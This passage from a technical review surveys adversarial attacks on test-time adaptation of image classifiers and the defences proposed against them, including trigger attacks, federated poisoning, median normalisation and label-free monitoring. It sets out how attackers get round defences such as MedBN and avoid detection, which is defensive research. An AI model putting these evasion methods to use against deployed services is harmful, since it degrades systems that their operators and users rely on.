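
A targeted attack doesn't require true labels, but the attacker usually has to see the image they want the model to misclassify. Nguyen and Nguyen replace this requirement with a *trigger*, a pattern that the attacker puts in the victims' images. It could be a sticker on an object that the victim's camera records, or a digital mark in material that the victim's application processes. The attacker wants the model to give the target label to every image with the trigger, whatever else the image shows, and to classify other images normally. Older *backdoor attacks* produce the same behaviour by tampering with the training data or the model, whereas in this attack the model is clean until it adapts.

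The grey-box attacker cannot see anyone else's images, so they practise the attack using their own images. In each of 500 rounds, they randomly divide these images into three groups: 5 to 20 per cent serve as victims and receive the trigger, 40 to 60 per cent carry the perturbations being developed, and the rest serve as benign samples. Regrouping the images at random keeps the perturbations from depending on one particular set of accompanying images.

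Neither loss uses true labels. The main loss is the cross-entropy between the predictions for the mock victims and the target label. The stealth loss is the divergence described earlier, computed on the mock benign samples.

The gradients of the two losses conflicted in 99.9 per cent of steps, and adding the losses together reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 37.65 per cent. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore keep each update close to the gradient of the main loss and restrict movement most tightly along the line towards the stealth gradient. This raised the success rate to 91.03 per cent, compared with 87.43 per cent for the main loss alone.

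The added loss term made the attack only slightly harder to detect by the paper's two main measures. The shift in the distribution of prediction entropies was 0.225, down from 0.245 with the main loss alone, and the change in how consistently the model classifies altered copies of an image stayed at about 20. The clearer gain is that the model predicts each class at close to its normal frequency, whereas the main loss alone produces a visible excess of the target label.

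The table shows success rates for TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, another entropy-based method. Half the images in each batch of 200 were the attacker's, and the perturbation limit was 16/255. One trigger was a wave pattern over the whole image, and the other was a set of patches in the corners.

| Benchmark | Wave trigger (%) | Corner patches (%) | No attack, either trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
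| CIFAR-10-C | 89.59–95.90 | 79.28–93.33 | 2.77–3.64 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.93–81.49 | 88.04–93.47 | 0.07–0.96 |
| ImageNet-C | 95.22–96.99 | 88.48–92.49 | 0.00–0.11 |

These rates depend on the attacker's large share. Average success fell to about 60 per cent when the share varied evenly between 10 and 50 per cent from batch to batch, and to about 38 per cent when the share stayed mostly near 10 per cent. Success also depends on the network. With a 50-layer network in place of the 32-layer one, success with the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 40.63 to 76.09 per cent.

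The attacker must also be able to influence what the victims submit, which DIA's attacker cannot do, and the victims' images must reach the service in the same batch as the attacker's. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign may easily influence the victims' images, but has no obvious way to get them into the same batch as their own.

The baselines in this study offer some evidence about whether FCA could work without other users' images. When Nguyen and Nguyen applied FCA's losses to the attacker's own images, success against TENT with the wave trigger reached 54.80 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and 92.08 per cent on ImageNet-C. But the goal was different from FCA's, and they don't explain how they added a target label to losses that contain none. The result suggests that feature-based losses can carry over to unseen images, but it doesn't show how much benign error FCA would cause under the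 same restriction.

### Poisoning across a federation

In *federated learning*, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates without seeing the data. If each device also adapts at test time, one device's malicious images can affect the others through the combined model. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) applies NHE and BLE in this setting, again with the true labels of the attacker's own images. The attacker sees each shared model the server sends out, but not the other devices' data or updates. It estimates the next shared model from the recent ones.

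Their threat model describes a single malicious device, but in the main experiment five of the ten devices are malicious, and half of each malicious device's batch is poisoned. With plain averaging of updates, the attack reduced the accuracy of benign devices running TENT from 81.19 to 77.95 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.13 to 55.15 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. For devices running CoTTA, accuracy fell from 81.61 to 74.82 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.94 to 50.67 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. This would make CoTTA more vulnerable than TENT, whereas Su and colleagues found the reverse on a single service.

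A control in the same table casts doubt on that reversal. Iftee and colleagues also ran the attack with no sharing between devices, so the malicious devices could not affect the benign ones. CoTTA's accuracy on benign devices still fell, by 3.33 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.51 on CIFAR-100-C. Even a frozen model lost about a point on CIFAR-100-C. Some other difference between the clean and attacked runs must explain these drops, perhaps the choice of images on the benign devices. Compared with the runs without sharing, the attack lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 3.63 points for CoTTA and 3.02 for TENT, and on CIFAR-100-C by 11.06 and 12.03. By this measure, the two methods look about equally vulnerable.

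TePA's label-free loss did well here. With TENT and plain averaging, it left benign devices at 78.99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 77.47 under NHE without the feature-consistency term and 77.95 with it. On CIFAR-100-C, TePA did more damage (56.86 per cent) than NHE without the term (58.30) and slightly less than NHE with it (55.15). Iftee and colleagues write that the term improves the attack, but it made NHE slightly weaker on CIFAR-10-C.

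### The assumptions side by side

The table sets out what each attacker needs. "Own images" means that the attacker must know the true labels of the images they submit.

| Attack | True labels needed | Sees other users' images | Model access | When the malicious images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, indiscriminate | All benign samples | Yes | Current parameters | In the victims' batch |
| DIA, plain targeted | None | Yes | Current parameters | In the victims' batch |
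| FCA | None | Yes | Current or initial parameters | In the victims' batch |
| TePA | None in the loss; labelled data to train the surrogate | No | None | Before the victims, by Su and colleagues' account |
| DIA, as adapted by Su and colleagues | Own images | No | Initial parameters | During use |
| NHE and BLE | Own images | No | Initial parameters and returned probabilities | During use, apparently between benign batches |
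| Trigger attack | None; only a target label | No, but places a trigger in them | Initial parameters | In the victims' batch |
| FedPoisonTTP | Own images | No | Each shared model the server sends out | During adaptation on the attacker's devices |

Only a few published comparisons change one row entry at a time. Rifat and colleagues varied the labels, running DIA with true and then predicted ones. Su and colleagues varied model access, using the checkpoint, the surrogate and the current model. They also varied timing alone, by concentrating the same number of malicious images in a short period. On CIFAR-10-C this raised average error from 21.73 to 24.25 per cent under TePA, but only from 36.25 to 36.78 per cent under NHE.

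Other comparisons change several things at once. The original DIA and its adapted version differ in the images the attacker sees and the model they compute on, and the experiments also differ in network, severity, perturbation limit and the attacker's share. We therefore cannot tell from adapted DIA's small effect which restriction weakened it. In Su and colleagues' table, NHE and BLE have an updated surrogate and the feature-consistency term, while adapted DIA has neither. When Su and colleagues gave DIA both, TENT's error rose only from 26.04 to 27.02 per cent, compared with 73.86 per cent under NHE. Most of the difference between DIA and NHE therefore comes from the loss and how the attack uses its images.

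None of these studies isolates the effect of seeing other users' images on indiscriminate attacks. FCA would suit such a test because it needs no labels, whether or not the attacker sees those images. An experimenter could compute FCA's loss on the benign samples in the batch in one run and on an equal number of the attacker's own clean images in another, keep everything else fixed, and compare the error on benign samples.

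## Do the proposed defences stop an attacker who has no labels?

None of the proposed defences depends on whether the attacker has labels. They limit how much one image can change the batch statistics or the parameters, or they start from a model that is harder to disturb. Each defence weakens some attacks but has failed against others.

Wu and colleagues tested their defences against the plain targeted version of DIA, which needs no true labels, though its attacker can read the whole batch.

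### Mixing in the training statistics

Wu and colleagues propose that the service keep part of the fixed statistics from training:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Here $s$ marks the training (source) statistics, $t$ marks those of the current batch, and $\tau$ is the source weight. One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of $\tau$, but in the formula and the appendices a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the training statistics.

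In the earlier five-value example, the attacker raised the batch mean to 4, and the image with an activation of 3 changed class. If the mean stored from training is 2.5, a source weight of 0.6 gives a mixed mean of 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1, and the image still changes class. A weight of 0.8 gives a mixed mean of 2.8, and the image keeps its class. But an attacker with no perturbation limit can still push the mixed mean past 3 by raising the fifth activation above 15.

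The defence also loses some of the benefit of adaptation. Suppose nobody attacks, but fog lowers every activation by 1. The batch mean falls to 1.5 and the third image's activation to 2. The service keeps that image in class A only if the mixed mean is below 2, which requires a source weight below 0.5. Withstanding the attack required a weight above two-thirds, so no single weight handles both cases.

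Real networks allow more of a compromise between accuracy and robustness. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on corrupted images was generally best with a source weight of about 0.5 and dropped sharply above 0.7. They recommend 0.6, which reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on an ordinarily trained model by about 30 percentage points on the CIFAR benchmarks, with 40 malicious samples in a batch of 200.

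They also found that DIA changes the statistics most in the last few of the network's 53 normalisation layers, so they tried using only training statistics there. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious samples, doing this in the last eight layers reduced targeted success by about 40 points. With 40 malicious samples, DIA succeeds almost every time without a defence. Mixing at 0.6 and using only training statistics in the last 16 layers reduced this by only about 20 points for the ordinary model, so most attacks still worked.

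Rifat and colleagues tested mixing against their label-free attack, FCA. The table gives the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images when 20 per cent of each batch is malicious.

| Method | No attack, weight 0 (%) | FCA, weight 0 (%) | FCA, weight 0.4 (%) | FCA, weight 0.6 (%) | FCA, weight 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 19.98 | 38.87 | 37.70 | 36.21 | 34.22 |
| TENT | 19.72 | 37.95 | 35.26 | 34.48 | 33.56 |
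| EATA | 23.05 | 40.15 | 35.33 | 35.36 | 35.33 |
| SAR | 19.70 | 37.33 | 35.22 | 35.14 | 35.03 |
| SoTTA | 20.27 | 38.37 | 34.67 | 33.67 | 33.71 |

At a weight of 0.6, TeBN's error is still 16 points higher than without an attack, compared with 19 points higher when the service does not mix. Rifat and colleagues do not report the error without an attack at the other weights, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a weight of 0.8 raises error even on a clean stream. The defence itself may therefore cause part of the 34.22 per cent error.

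Rifat and colleagues also object that the defence depends heavily on the choice of weight, because the best weight differs between adaptation methods. Their figures only weakly support this. Between weights of 0.4 and 0.8, error changes by 3.48 points for TeBN but by less than two points for each of the other methods. Wu and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that an operator has to choose the weight without knowing what distribution shift will occur.

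### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues proposed median batch normalisation in *MedBN*. For each channel, the service takes the median $\eta$ of the activations in place of the mean, and measures the spread around it:

$$\eta = \mathrm{med}\{z_i\}, \qquad \rho^2 = \mathrm{mean}\{(z_i - \eta)^2\}$$

In the five-value example, raising the fifth activation from 2.5 to 10 moves the median from 2.5 to 3, and raising it further leaves the median at 3. The image with an activation of 4 therefore keeps its class, whereas with the mean, any fifth activation above 10 would flip it. The image with an activation of 3 lands exactly on the boundary, so the median does not fully protect it.

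Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean without limit, while the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the set. That range can be wide. If three of seven users submit 10 and the benign values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 4, and none of the four benign images has a positive output.

The guarantee also does not cover $\rho$, which is still based on a mean. If the fifth activation is 100, $\rho$ rises to about 43, and the image with an activation of 4 gets a normalised value of 0.02, which has the right sign but gives the next layer almost no signal. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended strongly but reduced accuracy substantially.

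The main tests used the highest corruption severity and no perturbation limit. The table shows TeBN with ordinary and with median normalisation. For each type of normalisation, added error is the benign error under the indiscriminate attack minus the error without an attack.

| Benchmark | Malicious samples | Targeted success, ordinary / median (%) | Added error, ordinary / median (points) | Cost of the median without an attack (points) |
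|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 of 200 | 83.91 / 19.16 | 16.10 / 7.15 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 of 200 | 91.78 / 2.80 | 19.72 / 7.78 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 of 200 | 97.78 / 0.36 | 14.84 / 0.19 | 2.93 |

Only the indiscriminate attacks used true labels of benign samples, and they used all of them. Median normalisation appears effective against both indiscriminate and targeted attacks, with little downside, but it protects less as the share of malicious samples grows. On CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks succeeded against it 7.07 per cent of the time with 10 malicious samples and 38.27 per cent with 80.

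These tests have a flaw that giving the attacker labels would not fix. The attacker in *MedBN* knows the defence and computes gradients through it. But the median has no gradient with respect to the fifth activation, since raising that activation from 10 to 11 leaves the median at 3. Nguyen and Nguyen call this *gradient masking*, meaning that the attack may fail because it has little gradient to follow, even though harmful images exist. The spread $\rho$ still passes some gradient to every image.

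An attacker can target MedBN by computing the attack on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation, because images that shift the mean of many activations often shift the median too. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack, computed this way, still succeeded against MedBN about 80 per cent of the time, compared with around 90 per cent without the defence. Rifat and colleagues did the same with FCA and judged MedBN largely ineffective, although they published the error rates only as a bar chart.

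Nguyen and Nguyen's result is less informative about small attackers, because their attacker normally controls half of each batch, and the median's guarantee no longer holds at that share. Rifat and colleagues' attacker usually controls 20 per cent, well within the range where the guarantee holds, so their result is more damaging for MedBN.

Park and colleagues tested an attack they call adaptive, which adds a term to the attacker's loss to keep the median of the malicious samples close to the median of the benign ones. Against TENT with median normalisation, this attack succeeded in 7.47 per cent of trials, compared with 18.36 per cent for the ordinary attack. An attacker who knew the defence would leave the extra term out, so the test provides no evidence of robustness.

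### Filtering samples and smoothing the updates

EATA, SAR and SoTTA exclude samples from the gradient step if their predictions are too uncertain. This stops attacks that work by making predictions uncertain, such as NHE, but most malicious samples do not need uncertain predictions. The losses in DIA and FCA are computed from the predictions or features of benign images, and do not require predictions on the malicious images to be uncertain.

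Malicious samples tend to have low entropy. Park and colleagues filled 20 per cent of each CIFAR-10-C batch with DIA samples. They found that at least 15 per cent of the samples that passed the filters of ETA (EATA without its penalty on parameter changes) and SoTTA were malicious. Rifat and colleagues found that most FCA samples had low entropy. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their malicious samples had lower entropy than benign ones, and they attribute this to an optimisation that reduces uncertainty to secure the target label.

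Another likely reason is that the malicious samples' features move away from those of the benign samples in the deeper layers, as Park and colleagues' plots show. Features far from the rest can produce extreme class scores, and therefore confident predictions. No one has tested this explanation directly.

Even a perfect filter would act too late to protect the batch statistics. Wu and colleagues ran DIA against ETA, which filters samples, and TENT, which does not. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, the targeted success rate was higher against ETA (89.87 per cent) than against TENT (83.87 per cent). With five malicious samples on ImageNet-C, it was lower against ETA (41.33 per cent) than against TENT (75.73 per cent).

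SAR and SoTTA use *sharpness-aware* updates, which favour parameter values around which the loss changes little. These updates protect a model from samples with large, erratic gradients, but Park et al. and Rifat et al. both found many malicious samples with small gradients, so the updates do little to stop them.

The two groups disagree about how well SoTTA as a whole resists attack. Park and colleagues measured 21.47 per cent targeted success against it on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 72.36 per cent against TENT. In Rifat and colleagues' tests, FCA raised SoTTA's error about as much as it raised TeBN's. The results probably differ because the groups handled batch statistics differently. SoTTA normally keeps a running average of these statistics, starting from the training statistics, and Park and colleagues attribute its resistance to this average. In Rifat and colleagues' mixing experiment,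 SoTTA's error at a source weight of zero is the same as in their main comparison, so they seem to have left the running average out of that comparison.

A running average carries the effects of an attack into later batches. Park and colleagues tested a running average with no gradient step. Under the indiscriminate attack, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 21.65 per cent when they attacked a single batch and rose to 28.79 per cent when they attacked every batch. But TeBN's error also rose, from 31.02 to 35.30 per cent, even though TeBN keeps nothing between batches. Some other difference between the two experiments must explain TeBN's rise, and it may explain much of the running average's rise too.

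### Averaging the weights

CoTTA averages the model's parameters over time, so a single bad update changes the model only slightly. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, this reduced the trigger attack's success rate to 13.60 per cent with the wave pattern and 12.95 per cent with corner patches. When they applied ordinary alterations such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the malicious images, the success rate rose again to 41.44 and 41.59 per cent respectively.

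The proposed explanation for the recovery is that fragile perturbations push the parameters in inconsistent directions, which cancel out when averaged, while sturdier ones push the same way each time. But CoTTA also learns from several altered views of each image, and the alterations may destroy a fragile perturbation before it reaches the average. Testing CoTTA with the average but without the altered views would show which part causes the recovery.

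CoTTA still prevented more than half of these attacks and also resisted Su and colleagues' attacks well. However, Nguyen and Nguyen did not optimise their attack against the averaging, so an attacker may be able to exceed 41 per cent.

### Starting from an adversarially trained model

In *adversarial training*, developers train a model on images altered to make it fail, so that small changes to an image affect the model's activations less. Wu and colleagues found that this training reduced DIA's targeted success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 percentage points when eight images in the batch were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

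Rifat and colleagues tested the approach against FCA on a 28-layer wide residual network. They also tested a model trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image to prepare the model for corruptions, not attacks. The table gives benign error for TeBN when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Source model | CIFAR-10-C, no attack (%) | CIFAR-10-C, FCA (%) | CIFAR-100-C, no attack (%) | CIFAR-100-C, FCA (%) |
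|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 17.14 | not reported | 31.27 | not reported |
| AugMix | 15.37 | 24.33 | 29.34 | 36.41 |
| Adversarial training | 19.21 | 21.44 | 42.04 | 43.01 |

Of the defences Rifat and colleagues tested, adversarial training limits FCA's effect the most. The attack adds only 2.23 points to the model's error on CIFAR-10-C and 0.97 on CIFAR-100-C. But on CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training raises error by 10.77 points when there is no attack. The AugMix model makes fewer errors on that dataset under attack than the adversarially trained model makes when not attacked, so an operator who wants the fewest total errors would choose AugMix even if every batch were attacked.

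Adversarial training's effect on accuracy depends on the benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT made slightly fewer errors with the adversarially trained model than with the standard one. Wu and colleagues found that, after adaptation, adversarially trained models also did better than a standard model on CIFAR-10-C, but about equally well on ImageNet-C and worse on CIFAR-100-C.

The protection also depends on the perturbation limit. Rifat and colleagues tested a model trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the same limit they gave the attacker. When they instead limited the total size of the change to each image, FCA added 4.24 points for TeBN on CIFAR-10-C and 4.40 on CIFAR-100-C. An attacker has no limit if nobody inspects the images, as in Wu and colleagues' tests with 32 malicious images.

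### What can an operator notice without labels?

The operator has no true labels either, so they would not see TeBN's error rise from about 20 to 39 per cent under FCA. They can only monitor quantities that don't require labels.

The simplest signal to monitor is how often the model predicts each class. On CIFAR-10-C, Nguyen and Nguyen measured the divergence between the class frequencies with and without an attack. It was above 0.03 for their adapted version of FCA, which made the model predict some classes visibly too often, and 0.006 for their own trigger attack.

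Tracking how often the model predicts each class should reveal attacks that push many images towards one class. It should miss BLE, which assigns each class a different wrong class. If the classes are equally common and the model swaps them as BLE intends, every class gains as many images as it loses, so the frequencies stay the same. A targeted attack on one image changes a single prediction in a batch of 200, which would be too small a change to detect this way. Ordinary changes in what users photograph also shift the frequencies and would cause false alarms.

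The next table compares how detectable three attacks are, using Nguyen and Nguyen's two main measures. Each cell gives the shift in prediction entropies and then the change in consistency across altered copies of an image, averaged over adaptation methods and triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted the first two attacks to their setting.

| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
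| FCA, adapted | 0.60 / 28.06 | 0.62 / 19.09 | 0.60 / 31.07 |
| Su and colleagues' attack, adapted | 0.16 / 18.08 | 0.10 / 14.39 | 0.15 / 17.95 |
| Trigger attack | 0.23 / 21.14 | 0.16 / 15.36 | 0.24 / 22.29 |

FCA stands out on both measures, so it is the attack an operator watching entropy would be most likely to notice. But these figures compare an attacked run with an unattacked run on the same benign images. An operator never sees the unattacked run and can only compare new batches with earlier ones. Nguyen and Nguyen do not report how much the measures change when the weather turns from fog to snow, so we don't yet know whether a shift of 0.60 would stand out from normal variation.

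Other methods, such as AETTA, try to estimate accuracy itself. AETTA randomly switches off parts of the network and counts how often the predictions change, on the assumption that frequent changes mean the model is often wrong. This should work best against attacks that leave the model uncertain. If an attack made the model consistently and confidently wrong, its predictions would rarely change, and AETTA could give it a high accuracy estimate.

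*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes an alarm with a statistical guarantee. The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the model's risk during use exceeds an upper bound on its risk on source data. The operator has labels for the source data, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough for the source risk. Its margin is $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled images and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 images and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the margin is 5.5 percentage points.

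During use, a label-free score $u$, such as the model's uncertainty, has to stand in for the loss. The alarm uses a lower bound on

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) \;-\; P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0,\; z_0 \le \tau)$$

The first term is how often the score has exceeded its threshold $\lambda$ over $t$ steps. The second is how often the score exceeds $\lambda$ on source data even though the true loss $z$ is within the acceptable limit $\tau$ (not a source weight here). The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a set of bounds that hold at every step simultaneously, so the operator can check the alarm after every batch without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

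The difference bounds the risk only if such false warnings are no more common during use than on source data. An attacker could break that condition by making the model uncertain about images it still classifies correctly, which would set off the alarm needlessly. Confident errors, by contrast, keep the score low and do not set off the alarm.

Averaging over time also makes short attacks hard to detect. If FCA adds 19 points of error in one batch out of 100, the average rises by 0.19 points, far less than the margin on the source side. A sustained attack would raise it by the full 19 points, provided that the score follows the errors. Severe corruption, such as snow, also raises the risk, so the operator could not tell from an alarm alone whether there was an attack.

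The operator could use labelled source images more directly, by corrupting some to resemble the incoming stream and placing ten in every batch. After ten batches, the error rate on these 100 images would have a standard error of about four percentage points, small enough to detect a rise of 19 points. This check would work whether or not the model was confident, but it would miss an attack on a single image, and an insider who recognised the labelled images could craft an attack that didn't raise the error rate on them. None of the studies of these attacks reports trying this check.

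## Why do published error rates on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C differ so much?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, TENT misclassified 62.39 per cent of benign ImageNet-C images when an attacker controlled ten images in each batch of 200. Su and colleagues measured an error rate of 63.49 per cent for the same method and benchmark with no attacker. Both groups used a 50-layer residual network, but Su and colleagues tested at the highest corruption severity and Wu and colleagues at the middle one. Therefore, readers can't judge an attack from an error rate without knowing the settings.

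The term "attack success rate" can also mislead, because papers use it for different measures. Su and colleagues use it for the error on benign images, so their CIFAR-10-C table gives TENT a rate of 19.72 per cent even when nobody attacks it. Wu and colleagues use it for the share of chosen images that receive the target label, and Nguyen and Nguyen use it for the share of images with a trigger that receive that label.

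The table lists the settings of each study's main experiments. The number in a model's name is its number of layers. WideResNet and ResNeXt are variants of the residual network (ResNet).

| Study | Model | Severity | Batch size | Malicious share | Perturbation limit | Attack steps | Adaptation carries over between corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-26 (CIFAR), ResNet-50 (ImageNet-C) | 3 | 200 | Up to 20% (CIFAR), up to 10% (ImageNet-C) | None | 500 | Not stated |
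| Rifat and colleagues | ResNet-32 (CIFAR), ResNet-50 (ImageNet-C) | 1–5 (CIFAR), 3 (ImageNet-C) | 200 | 20% | 8/255 | 100 | Not stated |
| Su and colleagues | WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10-C), ResNeXt-29 (CIFAR-100-C), ResNet-50 (ImageNet-C) | 5 | Not in main text | 50% | About 76/255 | 40 | Yes |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | ResNet-32 (CIFAR), ResNet-50 (ImageNet-C) | 1–5 (CIFAR), 3 (ImageNet-C) | 200 | 50% | 16/255 | 500 | Not in main text |

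Wu and colleagues pass the updated parameters from each batch to the next, but do not say whether they restore the original model when the corruption changes. Restoring it would not affect TeBN, which keeps nothing between batches.

### The error before anyone attacks

With no attack, TeBN misclassified 10.73 per cent of CIFAR-10-C images in Wu and colleagues' tests and 19.98 per cent in Rifat and colleagues' tests. Differences in corruption severity probably explain only part of this gap. Wu and colleagues used level 3, while Rifat and colleagues averaged over levels 1 to 5. Because level 3 is the midpoint of that range, the average will be higher than the level 3 error only if error rises faster at the upper levels than at the lower ones.

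The network probably matters more. Wang and colleagues, who also used a 26-layer residual network, measured 17.3 per cent error with recomputed statistics at the highest severity, which is lower than Rifat and colleagues' average over all five levels. Depth is an unlikely cause, because the deeper network has the higher error. Wu and colleagues trained their own CIFAR networks and Rifat and colleagues downloaded theirs, so the networks may differ in width, training or both.

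Rifat and colleagues' other experiments confirm that the choice of network can change the error considerably. On CIFAR-100-C, TeBN's error without an attack was 51.44 per cent with ResNet-32, 45.55 per cent with MobileNet-v2 and 31.27 per cent with a 28-layer wide residual network.

Even identical baseline error rates may not be comparable. Rifat et al. and Su et al. both report an error of 19.72 per cent for TENT on CIFAR-10-C without an attack, but Su et al. tested a wide residual network at the highest severity, while Rifat et al. tested ResNet-32 and averaged over all severities.

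Adaptation that carries over from one corruption to the next can also change the baseline error. Su and colleagues let each method adapt to all the corruptions in turn, which may be why TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C was nearly twice EATA's even without an attack.

### How the attacker's settings change the damage

The share of malicious images in a batch has a large effect on the error rate. With TeBN on ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack raised the error rate by 9.45 points when five images in a batch of 200 were malicious, by 19.21 points with ten, and by 31.24 points with twenty.

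The share can also change which network appears safest. The table shows how often Wu and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded against TeBN on CIFAR-10-C.

| Malicious samples | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-26 (%) | WideResNet-28 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 41.73 | 25.87 | 16.27 |
| 20 of 200 | 60.13 | 55.47 | 46.00 |
| 40 of 200 | 79.07 | 92.80 | 93.73 |

VGG-19, an older design with fewer normalisation layers, is the easiest of the three to attack with ten malicious images and the hardest with forty. Wu and colleagues first proposed that networks with more normalisation layers are more vulnerable, but after seeing these results they limited the claim to attackers with enough malicious images.

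In Wu and colleagues' targeted attacks on ImageNet-C, a perturbation limit of 32/255 made almost no difference, but at 8/255 the attacker needed 32 malicious images to succeed nearly every time, up from 16 with no limit. Nguyen and Nguyen used a limit of 16/255 and cited Su and colleagues for it, but Su and colleagues' main experiments allowed changes almost five times as large.

Limiting pixel changes is also only one way to keep malicious images inconspicuous. Wu and colleagues also added artificial snow or fog to clean photographs, optimised its pattern for the attack, and placed the resulting images among benign ones with the same kind of weather. With 20 such images on ImageNet-C, targeted attacks on TeBN succeeded in 64 per cent of trials with snow and 84 per cent with fog. With 20 unrestricted images, every attack succeeded.

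### Why does the same attack add 31 points in one study and 8 in another?

With TeBN on ImageNet-C, DIA with true labels added 31.24 points of error in Wu and colleagues' tests and 7.76 in Rifat and colleagues' tests, although the second attacker controlled twice as many images. Each malicious image caused about 2.8 additional errors in the first study and 0.3 in the second. Both studies used severity 3, batches of 200 and a 50-layer residual network, and both gave the attacker the labels. Several other settings changed:

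- **Perturbation limit:** none in Wu and colleagues' tests, 8/255 in Rifat and colleagues'.
- **Malicious share:** 10 per cent, then 20 per cent. On its own, this change should have made the second attack stronger.
- **Attack steps:** 500 steps of 1/255, then 100 steps of 2/255.
- **Model weights:** Wu and colleagues downloaded a standard model from RobustBench, a public collection. Rifat and colleagues used the second set of ResNet-50 weights from the software library torchvision, which its developers trained for longer and with heavier image augmentation than the first set.
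- **Test images:** Wu and colleagues used 5,000 images for each corruption. Rifat and colleagues do not give a number.

The starting point of the attack may differ too, because Rifat and colleagues don't specify theirs.

The CIFAR results suggest that the perturbation limit alone doesn't explain the difference. The next table compares the two studies on all three benchmarks. The columns for correct predictions lost show the added error divided by the percentage of images that TeBN classified correctly before the attack, since only those images can become new errors.

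| Benchmark | Added error, Wu and colleagues (points) | Added error, Rifat and colleagues (points) | Correct predictions lost, Wu and colleagues (%) | Correct predictions lost, Rifat and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 17.29 | 14.13 | 19 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 23.89 | 12.77 | 36 | 26 |
| ImageNet-C | 31.24 | 7.76 | 60 | 14 |

On CIFAR-10-C, both attackers controlled 20 per cent of the batch, and the attack with no limit and five times as many steps did hardly more damage than the other. The limit may have mattered more than this suggests if Rifat and colleagues' CIFAR network was easier to disturb. But the limit clearly doesn't reduce the damage by a fixed proportion that readers could apply to other results.

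Changing the network alone can make a large difference. When Rifat and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with MobileNet-v2 on ImageNet-C and kept the 8/255 limit, DIA raised the error rate by 17.36 points instead of 7.76. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, switching to MobileNet-v2 changed the added error by little more than a point. The ResNet-50 weights may therefore be a large part of why the ImageNet-C increase was only 7.76 points.

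Wu and colleagues' tests of models trained with heavier augmentation offer some support for this. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, targeted attacks on TeBN succeeded 80.80 per cent of the time against the standard ResNet-50, 72.53 per cent against one trained with AugMix and 67.20 per cent against one trained with DeepAugment, another augmentation method. With 20 malicious images, every attack succeeded against all three models, so augmentation offers limited protection against targeted attacks.

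Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the 8/255 limit may have only a modest effect. In their targeted attacks, the limit roughly doubled the number of malicious images needed, and Rifat and colleagues' attacker had twice as many. If the same trade-off held for indiscriminate attacks, the larger share of malicious images would approximately cancel out the limit's effect. This estimate is crude because it is based on attacks with a different goal and success rates close to 100 per cent. Running DIA at 8/255 on both sets of ResNet-50 weights would show how much of the gap is due to the weights.

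### Damage in the same batch and damage that lasts

"Benign error" can mean errors on images in the same batch as the malicious samples, or errors on images that arrive later. An attack can cause errors on later images only by changing something the service keeps, such as the model's parameters.

Wu and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues both measure damage in the attacked batch. For methods with a gradient step, Wu and colleagues' figures may also include damage from earlier attacks, because the updated parameters carry over to the next trial. But the attack added slightly less error to TENT than to TeBN on all three benchmarks (29.57 points compared with 31.24 on ImageNet-C), and it should have added more if that damage had built up. DIA therefore seems to do little lasting harm, as expected, since it ignores the gradient step when choosing pixels.

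Su and colleagues argue that measuring damage in the attacked batch can overstate the risk, because the attacker may tailor the malicious images to that batch's statistics without corrupting the adaptation itself. Their own figures mainly measure lasting damage if malicious and benign images arrive in separate batches, as their appendix describes.

The measurement left out any harm confined to the attacked batch. This is another reason not to attribute the weak results of the adapted version of DIA only to the attacker's inability to see other users' images.

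Nguyen and Nguyen measure success on the images in the attacked batch that contain a trigger, and their main results don't include benign error or damage to later batches. They compute their attack on the initial model without simulating a gradient step, so it probably works largely through the batch statistics. Testing it on TeBN would show whether the statistics are enough for the attack to work.

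A small lasting effect can cause more errors than a large temporary one. Suppose an attack raises the error rate on the 160 benign images in one batch by 14 percentage points and has no effect on later batches. It causes about 22 additional errors. An attack that raises the error rate by one point in each of the next 50 batches of 200 images causes 100 additional errors.

### What the synthetic corruptions leave out

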